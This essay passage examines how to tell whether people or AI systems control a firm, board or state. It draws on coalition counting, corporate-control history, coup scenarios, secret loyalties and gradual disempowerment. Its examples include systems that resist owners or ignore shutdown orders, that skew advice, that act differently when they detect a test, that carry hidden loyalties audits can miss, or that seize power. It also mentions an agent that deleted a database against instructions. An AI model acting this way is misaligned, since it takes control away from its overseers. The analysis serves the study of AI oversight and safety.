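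Someone who thinks control passed in year six would say that for the next three years the owner got her way only because the system let her, as Pettit said of the slave with a kind master. But a firm's human employees could also lock the owner out if they all agreed to, and nobody thinks this means they control the firm. They are unlikely to agree, and the police and the courts would help her. So whether a system could prevail depends partly on who would help the owner and on how long the contest would last, since a system might hold out for a month and still lose in the end.

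The resistance line is more useful for forecasting. Suppose the system has a 1% chance of resisting in any year, and would win if it did. The owner has control now, because her orders work today, but she has about an 18% chance of losing the firm to the system within twenty years.

### Changing the orders

The line about orders comes closest to the ordinary meaning of control. It suggests an experiment in which the principal's orders change while the system and circumstances stay the same, to see which outcomes change. This would quickly distinguish between the two pricing systems that signed identical contracts for a year. The 1976 election made a similar change by giving the Federal Trade Commission new senators to answer to, but there was no second agency to compare it with.

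With software, the owner can compare the effects of different orders. She gives last month's enquiries to two copies of her system, telling one to favour long-standing customers and the other to favour margins. Suppose 300 of the enquiries came from long-standing customers, and the first copy quotes a lower price than the second for 240 of them. She then repeats the test with the same order for both copies, because AI systems often give different answers to the same question. If the first copy is still cheaper for 30 of the 300, the difference in orders accounts for only about 210 of the 240 lower prices. On this evidence, her orders determine roughly 70% of the 300 quotations.

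She can't do this for the firm's annual profit, since she can't run the grain market twice. She has to give a real order and wait for the result, without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

If a new order changes nothing, the system may not be the cause. For example, where competition fixes freight rates, a human manager couldn't have charged more either. To find out, the owner can keep her orders the same and try a different system. If the quotations change, the first system was determining them, and if they don't, the market probably was. She should also check whether the system ignores everyone's orders or only hers. If the year-nine version still follows the supplier's instructions, then the supplier, not the AI system, has taken control of the firm.

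A firm's owner who wants to know whether an AI system obeys her should count only the outcomes that change in the direction she intended. A change alone doesn't prove obedience, because a system that always did the opposite of what she said would also respond to every order. Once she noticed this, she could still run the firm through that system by asking for the opposite of what she wanted.

Choosing which orders to try is harder, because the ones that matter most are ones she would rarely give. A system might favour old customers, grain or timber exactly as she asked and still refuse to hand over the passwords, so a thousand quotations prepared as she asked are hardly any evidence that it would hand them over. She could rehearse taking back control by reclaiming the bank accounts for a week every year, but a system that detected the rehearsal might behave differently when she meant it.

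The most serious flaw is that the system may have influenced the orders themselves. Suppose the owner would order four grain ships after reading a neutral market report. Her system, which is biased towards growth, writes a report that dwells on rising demand, so she orders eight and it buys eight. She appears to have complete control, because it would have bought four if she had ordered four. But the system's bias led her to order the extra four.

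Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research organisation RAND, argues in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people are no longer in charge once AI has shaped all the options they see. This seems too strong, because every adviser shapes options. An owner who is correctly warned of a shortage of ships ought to change her order. The problem starts when her orders change with the system's aims even though the facts are the same.

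That suggests a second experiment. The owner gives the same market data to her own system and a rival supplier's, and has each write a report. She then gives each report to a different manager, both equally competent, and asks them to decide based on it. If one orders eight ships and the other four, she should find out whether the reports or the managers caused the difference, perhaps by swapping the reports and repeating the exercise. In his own work, Boudreaux takes the simpler precaution of setting out his ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. An owner who did the same would at least have a record of what she would have ordered without the system's advice.

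### Counting the groups that can decide

The cases so far have involved one principal with one set of orders. Members of a board or parliament want different things, so it is less clear whose orders to change. Social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, is one way to describe control in such cases. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses it to model how people could lose control collectively.

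They describe decision-making in terms of decisive coalitions, which are sets of decision-makers who settle the outcome whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. If the shipping firm had a board of three that decided by majority, any two directors would form a minimal decisive coalition, so there would be three such coalitions.

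| AI directors | All-human pairs | Mixed pairs | All-AI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

On a board with one AI director and two human directors, the two people can still pass anything they agree on. If a second AI system replaces one of them, that single appointment leaves the remaining person unable to pass anything alone and lets the two systems pass anything they both vote for without her.

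How much control the remaining person loses depends on how often the two systems agree. If they voted independently and each was equally likely to vote yes or no, they would disagree half the time, and her vote would decide those cases. Two copies of one model might agree 95 times in 100, so her vote would decide only the other five.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. A regulator who measured only size would miss every change shown in the table, because the minimal coalitions have two members in every row. Size does reflect a different kind of loss, which occurs when a board shrinks from five people to three. The minimal coalitions then shrink from three members to two, and their number falls from ten to three, though every member is still human.

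Moon and Boudreaux call this kind of loss human disenfranchisement, meaning that fewer people take part in decisions. They call giving seats to AI systems AI enfranchisement. Their remaining pathway is agenda control, which can also be analyzed by counting minimal coalitions. If a board of three people can adopt only plans that the system has put forward, every minimal coalition for a new plan consists of two people and the system. The system can block change by not proposing it, but it can't impose change because the board can reject its plans.

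When a board needs more than a simple majority to act, people lose control before AI systems gain it. On a board of seven that needs five votes, either side can decide alone only if it holds at least five seats. With three or four AI directors, neither side can pass anything without the other. Under a simple majority, the fourth AI appointment would switch control from people to AI systems. The drawback of the stricter rule is that people lose the power to decide alone one appointment earlier. Deadlock also favors an AI system that runs the firm from day to day, because the system carries on whenever the board can't agree to stop it.

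Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in any group whose votes can decide a high-stakes matter. If every decision needed at least one human vote, two AI directors on a board of three could not pass anything without the human director. She could block any decision but would still need an AI director's vote to pass one.

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has given an AI system a vote on its board. The fund presented the system, SKAI, in October 2025, and its *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a digital independent director with voting rights. SKAI analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. It votes on strategic and financial matters, according to Marabai's *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025). The prime minister later chaired the first meeting in which SKAI took part,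 which covered the fund's results for the first nine months of the year, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*.

An AI system with one vote among many has little power of its own. On a board of six people and one AI system, any four people can outvote it. It would cast the deciding vote only if the people split three to three. That would happen 31% of the time if they all voted at random, and much less often if they usually agreed.

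The count also leaves out who tells the AI director how to vote. If an official writes SKAI's instructions and it follows them, that official has an extra vote and no power has passed to AI. If the other directors vote as SKAI recommends, it has far more power than one seat suggests. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns people's preferences into a decision. Asking whose preferences affect what the system does extends the changed-orders experiment to many principals. A person whose preferences never change the result has no control over it, whatever her formal position.

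Moon and Boudreaux also identify a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices and nobody outside it can affect anything. They propose this state as a marker for how close a society has come to irreversible loss. However, a firm whose one human owner has the final word has the same structure, with the owner as the coalition. Determining whether AI systems hold the concentrated control therefore requires checking who belongs to the coalition.

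Concentration alone doesn't explain why people couldn't reverse it. In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons: the AI systems would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Anyone who counts coalitions therefore needs separate evidence about whether AI systems would resist giving up power and how hard it would be for people to stop relying on them.

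### How shareholders lost control of companies

Economists have tried before to measure how much control a group of principals had lost. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that the owners of America's largest companies no longer controlled them. Their evidence came largely from Means's *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931).

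Means distinguished between ownership, management and control of a business, which people had conflated. Owners have an interest in the business, managers act for it, and whoever has power over it is in control. A child who inherits a factory owns it while a guardian controls it. For practical purposes, Means considered control to belong to whoever had the actual power to select the board of directors. This test is close to the withdrawal line, since a person who can replace the board can take back its mandate.

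He then classified the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929.

| Who had ultimate control | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 44% | 58% |
| Holders of a minority of the shares | 23% | 14% |
| People using a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Owners of nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |
| Owners of a majority of the shares | 5% | 2% |
| A receiver | 1% | negligible |

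The legal devices included pyramids, in which one company holds a majority of another, which holds a majority of a third. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid to control eight railroads with assets of over two billion dollars while investing less than twenty million.

Managers gained control without any legal device. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34% of its stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7%. A shareholder with so little could attend the annual meeting, where his vote hardly counted, stay away, or sign his vote over to a committee that the managers had appointed. The managers could therefore choose their own successors. Shareholders kept the right to elect the board, but it had become very hard to use against the managers.

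Control could also look secure until somebody tested it. John D. Rockefeller Jr. had substantially controlled the Standard Oil Company of Indiana for years with 14.5% of its voting stock. When he asked the chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused and would not let him use the company's machinery for collecting votes. Rockefeller had to canvass the shareholders at his own expense. Four days before the 1929 election, Rockefeller's side reportedly claimed a majority of the votes, while Stewart's claimed a majority of the shareholders. Rockefeller won with 59% of all outstanding votes. Means thought the case probably marked the dividing line between control by a minority owner and control by managers, and he wondered whether a less rich and famous man could have won with the same stake.

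Even Rockefeller could not have been sure before the fight whether he still had control. A shipowner could not be sure either if her AI system had never had a reason to resist her.

Cheffins and Bank (2009) recount in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* that later scholars disputed the figures. Berle and Means had classified 88½ companies as management-controlled, counting some jointly controlled companies as halves. Only 21 met their own clear standard of having no shareholder with 20% of the votes. In other cases, they presumed that managers were in control, or counted a company because its main shareholder was another company run by its own managers.

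In 1940 the government's Temporary National Economic Committee studied the 200 largest companies again and found that only 61 had no centre of control. The economist Robert Gordon then pointed out that many of the controlling groups in the committee's data combined two or more families or companies with fairly small stakes. He concluded that probably fewer than a third of the companies had a small, compact group that controlled them through its own shares. In 1966 Robert Larner, who counted a stake of 10% as control, found that 169 of the 200 largest companies had no controlling owner.

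Much of this disagreement came from the choice of cut-off for counting a shareholder as powerful. A later study of 3,607 American companies found that 60% had a shareholder with at least 10% of the shares, but only 28% had one with at least 20%. Cheffins and Bank conclude that the separation of ownership and control was never complete but is still a fair description of the typical very large company.

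A finding that managers have "lost control" of 40% of firms to AI would mean little unless readers knew the cut-off for losing control. Publishing the underlying figures, such as the share of quotations that respond to an order, would be more useful, because readers could apply their own cut-off. Those figures might still mislead, since 14.5% of the shares gave Rockefeller control but might not have been enough for another shareholder.

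### Whether there is a point at all

Means accepted that no sharp line separates those who control a business from those who merely have some power over it, and that any line depends on a definition chosen for a particular purpose. The shipowner's understanding of her system could likewise fade over a thousand contracts without her losing it at any single one. The distinction is still meaningful, because she could have control during the early contracts and only some power by the later ones, even if no exact moment marks the change.

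Control sometimes passes suddenly. When a three-member board gains its second AI member, AI systems hold a majority of the votes from that day, even if their influence on the directors' opinions has grown slowly.

The ability to judge proposals could also decline slowly at first and then disappear more quickly. A theoretical result from Acemoglu et al. (2026) gives a reason to expect this. In their model, people's own efforts to learn also add to a common stock of general knowledge. Accurate advice from AI agents improves each person's decisions today but gives people less reason to learn. If people respond strongly enough and the advice is more accurate than a certain threshold, the economy can tip into a state in which general knowledge eventually vanishes. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, modestly accurate AI can bring a net benefit in the model, while for very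 accurate AI the harm dominates. Society is more resilient to this collapse if people are good at sharing and pooling what they know. The result does not estimate where the threshold lies.

Suppose the shipping firm's chartering staff lose 10 units of know-how a year as people forget things and retire. With at least 50 units among them, they can teach newcomers enough to make up the loss, but with fewer they can replace only 5 a year. A department with 51 units can therefore carry on indefinitely. Nobody would notice anything unusual on the day it fell below 50, but from then on it would lose 5 units a year. Starting from 49, it would have nothing left after ten years.

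Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that, for people working to reduce the risks from AI, the point of no return matters more than the date of any visible takeover. He defined this point as the day they can no longer reduce those risks significantly, which could come years before AI systems hold any political power. In one of his examples, nobody knows how to align a superhuman system that is still confined, and other developers will soon build and release their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development or keeping them out of positions of power. In his last example, persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

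The shipowner can work out the last date on which she can start replacing the system. If it will fail on 1 December, replacing it takes nine months, and she has enough cash to last three months without it, she must start hiring by 1 June. If she starts on 2 June, she will run out of cash before the replacement is ready, even though the firm is still profitable that day and the system still does what she asks.

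That date depends on what else she can do. If a bank would lend her enough to survive for another six months, she could wait until the system failed and still save the firm. So a point of no return always depends on who is acting and what means they have. Kokotajlo defined his in terms of what a particular "we" can still do. He also allowed that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and that this might have begun already. If so, it would be most useful for the owner to ask how much she would lose with each month of delay.

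Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, treat loss of control as a matter of degree rather than a single point. They found that official definitions of it differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is close to the orders and withdrawal lines. By that definition, they say, control has arguably been lost already, for instance when a coding agent wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. The International AI Safety Report also requires that systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, which would exclude the database case.

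A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios of lost control, including 12 concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. It sorted these by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping both the system and what it has set in motion).

Their taxonomy has three degrees. A Deviation causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The line between the first two is about $1.4 billion of damage, which they adapted from an American government threshold for national-level events. Their scale is logarithmic:

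score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion).

A loss of $1 million scores 41, and the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62. Stix and colleagues say none of their boundaries are exact.

The transfer of control is better described in degrees than by a single date, but these degrees measure damage more than control. Stix and colleagues lacked separate data for severity and persistence, so they used the same estimate of damage for both. As a result, their chart can't distinguish a disaster that was easy to stop from one that was hard to stop. They also considered only harmful outcomes, and left out the gradual disempowerment of people because it is so uncertain. Their chart would therefore omit the shipping firm in year nine, which is making good money for an owner whose orders no longer have any effect.

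## Rulers and companies that hold power through AI systems

A head of state whose army and ministries ran on AI could lose control of her country in the same way the shipowner had lost control of one firm by year nine. At first, though, she might look more powerful than any ruler before her.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or warn the public. A workforce of AI systems loyal to one person would end that dependence. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts in areas like weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

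Suppose a president needs twenty commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each would obey with probability 0.8. If they decide independently, all twenty obey only about 1% of the time. If twenty copies of one AI system replace them, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that all twenty obey may be close to 80%. Real commanders watch what the others do, so their decisions aren't independent, and past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Copies would also refuse together, so the outcome depends largely on how the developer trained the system to treat illegal orders.

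Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make AI systems follow the law, but they think leaders might still get systems that are loyal to them personally. In one of their scenarios, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers because war is looming. The developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which takes priority. In another, a company's chief executive replaces his engineers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on until it reaches the systems used by the army. A few officials or executives might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to hack the army's machines or plan a more conventional seizure of power.

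Power could also end up in a few hands without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar describes a scenario in which the United States still holds elections. Biased AI systems run by technology companies help pick the candidates, nobody has a job, and voters choose whoever offers the best handouts. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. She says people today can always withhold their labour, but they would lose this leverage once AI systems could do all the work.

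In either case, fewer people would stand between the ruler and what the state does, but much more software would.

### Four versions of one takeover

Suppose a president's government has bought AI systems from a single company to run its army, police and ministries. One night the systems close parliament, occupy the state broadcaster and arrest the leaders of the opposition. In the morning the president announces that she will rule by decree. The public would see these events whichever of four kinds of system she had:

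- a frank system, which obeys her and explains itself;
- an opaque system, which obeys her but acts in ways she can't understand;
- a planted system, which is secretly loyal to the supplier's chief executive;
- a self-serving system, which pursues ends of its own.

Changing the orders would let us tell some of these apart. Suppose that a month later either the president or the chief executive orders the prisoners' release, while the other wants them held.

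| System | Only the president orders the release | Only the chief executive orders it |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | Prisoners go free | Prisoners stay |
| Opaque | Prisoners go free | Prisoners stay |
| Planted | Prisoners stay | Prisoners go free |
| Self-serving | Depends on what suits the system | Depends on what suits the system |

With the frank system, the president is in control because she ordered the arrests, knows how the system carried them out and can reverse them. This is true only if the system's explanations are true and include the options it rejected.

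The opaque system gets the same results in the table because anyone can see whether a prisoner has gone free. But if it has issued 9,000 decrees in the month and she orders it to run the economy for the benefit of small farmers, she can't tell whether it is doing so. She controls the outcomes she can check, but her control over the others depends on whether the system does what she means when nobody can check and whether its advice has changed what she wants. She can't observe either of these directly.

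Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a fictional Dr Reeves runs a centralized US AI project and fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he gives the order. The army soon deploys these systems, and when the American president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House. If the adviser was serving his aims, this was one man's coup. But an adviser with its own reasons for wanting every weapon under one man's nominal command might have made the same suggestion, and Reeves could not have told the difference.

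*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. A president's AI system that was secretly loyal to a chief executive, for example, would obey the president only until the president's orders conflicted with the chief executive's. The paper reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and that audits which only question the model from outside can miss them.

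A secretly loyal system doesn't always give its hidden principal control. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes a system that works out its principal's interests for itself and promotes them, possibly without the principal knowing. In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, xAI said that it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If nobody ordered it, Musk's opinions influenced the answers without Musk controlling them. A chief executive who can't send instructions to the system he planted is in a similar position, since it acts on its own estimate of what he would like.

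An AI system can also be loyal to an office, such as the presidency. It would then obey whoever it recognises as president, so command of the army after a disputed election could depend on which candidate it recognises.

The chief executive also risks losing his system's loyalty, because he relied on AI systems to plant it. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing the loyalty on intact, the chance that it survives ten generations is only about 60%. By then, he may be as mistaken about his system as the president is about hers.

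The self-serving system might have closed parliament because one ruler is easier to manage than 400 legislators. It obeys the ruler only while it needs her. Davidson and colleagues think a coup using such systems might well succeed until the systems seized power themselves. If that took five years, the ruler could stop them before then, but only if she found out what they intended. Who is in control depends on what would happen if she gave an order the system strongly opposed.

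### Control without understanding

The case that a president with an opaque system stays in control is better than it looks. Its strongest form draws on strategy-stealing, an idea from the mathematics of games. In some symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a sure way to win, because the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy herself.

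In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applied the idea to competition with unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with people's. He proposed assuming that whatever such an AI could do to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent. The group would end up with about as much "flexible influence", such as money and computing power, which they could later use for whatever they turn out to want.

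On this view, the president doesn't need to understand the 9,000 decrees as long as she has a loyal system that gathers resources as skilfully as a disloyal one would, protects them and keeps them available to her. For example, Christiano suggests instructing a system to earn the user money while keeping her in charge of the business that earns it. The president can leave the means to the system and decide later how to use the resources.

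This assumes her system is loyal. It describes what a loyal system could do for her, but she can't use it to find out whether hers is loyal.

The argument also assumes that loyalty puts a system at little disadvantage. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Wei Dai objected that a system which respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one which doesn't, especially if unaligned systems are around to exploit those mistakes. People also can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Suppose loyal systems start with 90% of the world's resources and unaligned ones with 10%. Their shares stay constant if both grow by 20% a year, but if waiting for people's approval cuts the loyal systems' growth to 15%, the loyal systems' share falls to about 52% in fifty years.

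Christiano replied that the system should rely on its own better judgment of which resources are useful, so the user's ignorance need not slow it down. He accepted that, in that case, "the user can't even tell whether they are in control of the situation". Staying in control therefore has to mean what she would count as control if she could think it through properly. He added that if a well-calibrated system with a good understanding of people overrode her, it should be right on average. Another participant, riceissa, objected that a system following the wishes she would have on reflection would probably leave the actual user unhappy.

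Trusting the system to be right on average means giving up much of the control over it. Suppose the president orders the system to shut down, but it keeps running because it predicts that she would prefer this on reflection. The outcome may match her considered wishes, but her order has had no effect, and a self-serving system would offer the same justification.

A loyal AI system can keep a ruler's options open for decades without making her better at choosing among them, so she may still use her influence badly. Christiano himself worried, for example, that people might entrust what they own to an unaligned AI because it looked promising at the time.

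In Means's example, a child inherits a factory. A faithful guardian could make her rich, but she would take control only when she grew up. A president whose AI system gets further ahead of her every year never reaches that point. Strategy-stealing is a good argument that the president could remain the one who benefits. To remain in control, she also needs the system to obey a plain order to stop or hand over control, even when it thinks she will regret the order.

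### Rulers who became puppets

The historian Yuval Noah Harari expects autocrats to fare badly with AI. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he observes that democratic revolutions never toppled a Roman emperor or a Soviet premier. The danger came from subordinates, who could overthrow a ruler or turn him into a puppet. An autocrat who gives AI systems too much power might become their puppet. Harari thinks democracies are safer. In a dictatorship, an AI would need to "manipulate just a single paranoid individual", but an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press.

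Suppose an AI system has a one-in-five chance of persuading any one person to give it control of the army. It needs to persuade only one person if a dictator is in charge, but if five officials must all agree and judge separately, its chance falls to about one in 3,000. This protection disappears if the five get their advice from the same system. Davidson and colleagues describe a military coup that succeeds because nearly all the officers consult one AI adviser, which the plotters have hacked.

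The Merovingian kings, who ruled the Franks from the late fifth century, became puppets of an official called the mayor of the palace. They let this official run the palace, and eventually the army and the kingdom. Einhard, a courtier of Charlemagne, wrote that the last of them sat on the throne with long hair and a beard and gave ambassadors the answers that others had taught him. When a king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel left the throne empty and ruled until his own death four years later. In 751 his son Pippin deposed Childeric III and became king with the pope's support.

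Einhard was not a neutral witness, since Charlemagne was Pippin's son and a story about useless kings justified their family's taking the throne. At least one later Merovingian king, Childebert III, was still ruling against his own mayor's family in court around 700.

The parallel has other limits. Unlike AI systems, the mayors had estates, armed followers and sons to provide for, and several of the kings were children. Nobody could test copies of Charles Martel on a thousand invented crises before appointing him, as a ruler could with an AI system. But the kings had one protection that a modern ruler might lack. The mayors needed the support of the other nobles, who long insisted on a Merovingian king. When an earlier mayor, Grimoald, put his own son on the throne in the seventh century, his rivals had him killed. A president who has replaced her officers and officials with AI systems has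 no comparable group to protect her position.

The Merovingian case mainly resembles the self-serving system. If a mayor had carried out every order, the king would have remained in charge, even if he understood little of the accounts. Harari's warning therefore depends on AI systems having their own goals or serving someone else's, and we can't learn whether they will from the history of ambitious men.

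*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the state even if no ambitious subordinate seizes power. It argues that states have served people's interests partly because they needed people to pay taxes, fight and staff the administration. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. If AI systems generated the revenue and did the work of soldiers and officials, every state could become less accountable in the same way.

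Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to lose influence along with citizens. A minister would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law means. People would still be sovereign in name, but the important decisions would no longer depend on citizens or politicians. This could happen even if each system did exactly what somebody had asked of it. The change would be hard to reverse, because a state that kept slower human judgment would fall behind its rivals.

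Suppose the president considers slowing the purchase of autonomous weapons. Her AI system tells her, truthfully, that a neighbour would overtake her within a year, so she never gives the order, though the system would have obeyed it. Arms races constrained rulers long before AI, and they limit what a ruler can achieve without giving anyone else control of her army. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have a stronger case about citizens, who lose the means to make a government listen to them, than about a ruler whose systems still obey her.

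### AI gaining power and people losing it

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes AI systems gaining power from humans losing it, which people often treat as the same thing. The paper describes two kinds of power. "Power to" is the capacity to do many different things, and "power over" is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. People are disempowered when someone holds power over them illegitimately. But someone can gain "power to" without disempowering anyone, as when a researcher finds a cure for cancer and gets rich while the patients get well. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about "power to", so on its own it doesn't show that people will lose power.

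Bales distinguishes three losses. In domination, people are subject to illegitimate power. In incapacitation, they lose the ability to build good lives. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The president with a frank system dominates her citizens, and if she is cruel she may incapacitate them too. But even if she ruled the whole world and everyone else lost their say, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because he counts the whims of a single dictator as human influence. His definition helps tell whether humans or AI systems are deciding, but not how bad the result is.

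With a self-serving system, the pattern could be reversed. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth and living well on it while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. He thinks the worst outcomes would require much stronger assumptions, especially that AI systems have goals so vast that they never have enough resources. For AI systems to rule people by force, they would also have to be able to overpower people, still have something to gain from their labour or fear from their resistance, and get more from force than from trade. He considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative.

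### Whose takeover it was

Suppose the president orders the system to end the unrest in three cities. It stops the food deliveries, and 100,000 people die.

If a frank system told the president the plan and she approved it, she used AI to commit an atrocity. If an opaque system killed people when she would have forbidden it, she carried out the takeover, but nobody chose the deaths. She may still be to blame for giving such an order to a system she couldn't follow. If a planted system killed them because the chief executive wanted the cities empty, humans carried out both the takeover and the killing, but the president appears responsible for what the chief executive did. It was an AI takeover only if the system was self-serving, even though the president signed the order.

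The chief executive's signature is the same in all four cases, so to tell them apart investigators would need the system's training records, its messages to her and, if possible, a copy of the system to test with different orders.

The classification also matters to people who estimate risks. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), introduced coups as a danger possibly comparable to misaligned AI. The two overlap, since a misaligned system might help someone stage a coup and then take power from that person. If a forecaster puts human takeovers at 4% and AI takeovers at 6%, and both figures include the same 2% for cases that start as one and end as the other, the total is 8%, not 10%.

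Each description also implies different safeguards. If a ruler controls an obedient AI system, making it more obedient makes things worse. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. They also want governments to divide the command of military AI so that no one person can direct enough of it to seize power. Systems trained to follow the law would sometimes have to refuse an order that a commander insists is legal. Davidson and colleagues admit it is unclear what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about the law.

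Someone who mainly fears self-serving AI will be wary of building an AI army that can overrule its commanders. A partial compromise is to let AI systems refuse to act but never resist being switched off, since an army that is switched off can't stage a coup. But a president who could switch off the systems that refuse might then install obedient ones, so someone else would have to control what replaces them.

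To guard against AI systems with secret loyalties, Davidson and colleagues recommend audits with access to a model's internal workings and training data, and security that holds even against the company's own executives. Kwon and colleagues say governments should also get their testing tools from a different source than the systems they test. Hadshar warned Qureshi that protection against one group can strengthen another. Audits for secret loyalties make a corporate coup harder, but they would also expose a well-meaning company that had hidden a way to disable its systems if a government misused them. Government oversight of AI companies has the same drawback because it gives officials more opportunity to abuse their position.

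Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring people's gradual loss of influence, which may happen without a culprit. They would track, for example, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how complex legislation has become, as a sign of whether people can still understand it.

A government that doesn't know which danger it faces could start by buying military AI from several suppliers. If each supplier's systems independently have a 10% chance of having a hidden loyalty or hidden aims, a government with one supplier faces a 10% risk. Buying from three lowers the risk to about 3%, the chance that at least two are compromised, provided any two could stop the third. The benefit shrinks if the suppliers copy one another's methods, or if one is so far ahead that the other two couldn't stop it. Using several suppliers also doesn't protect against a president whom all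 the systems openly obey.
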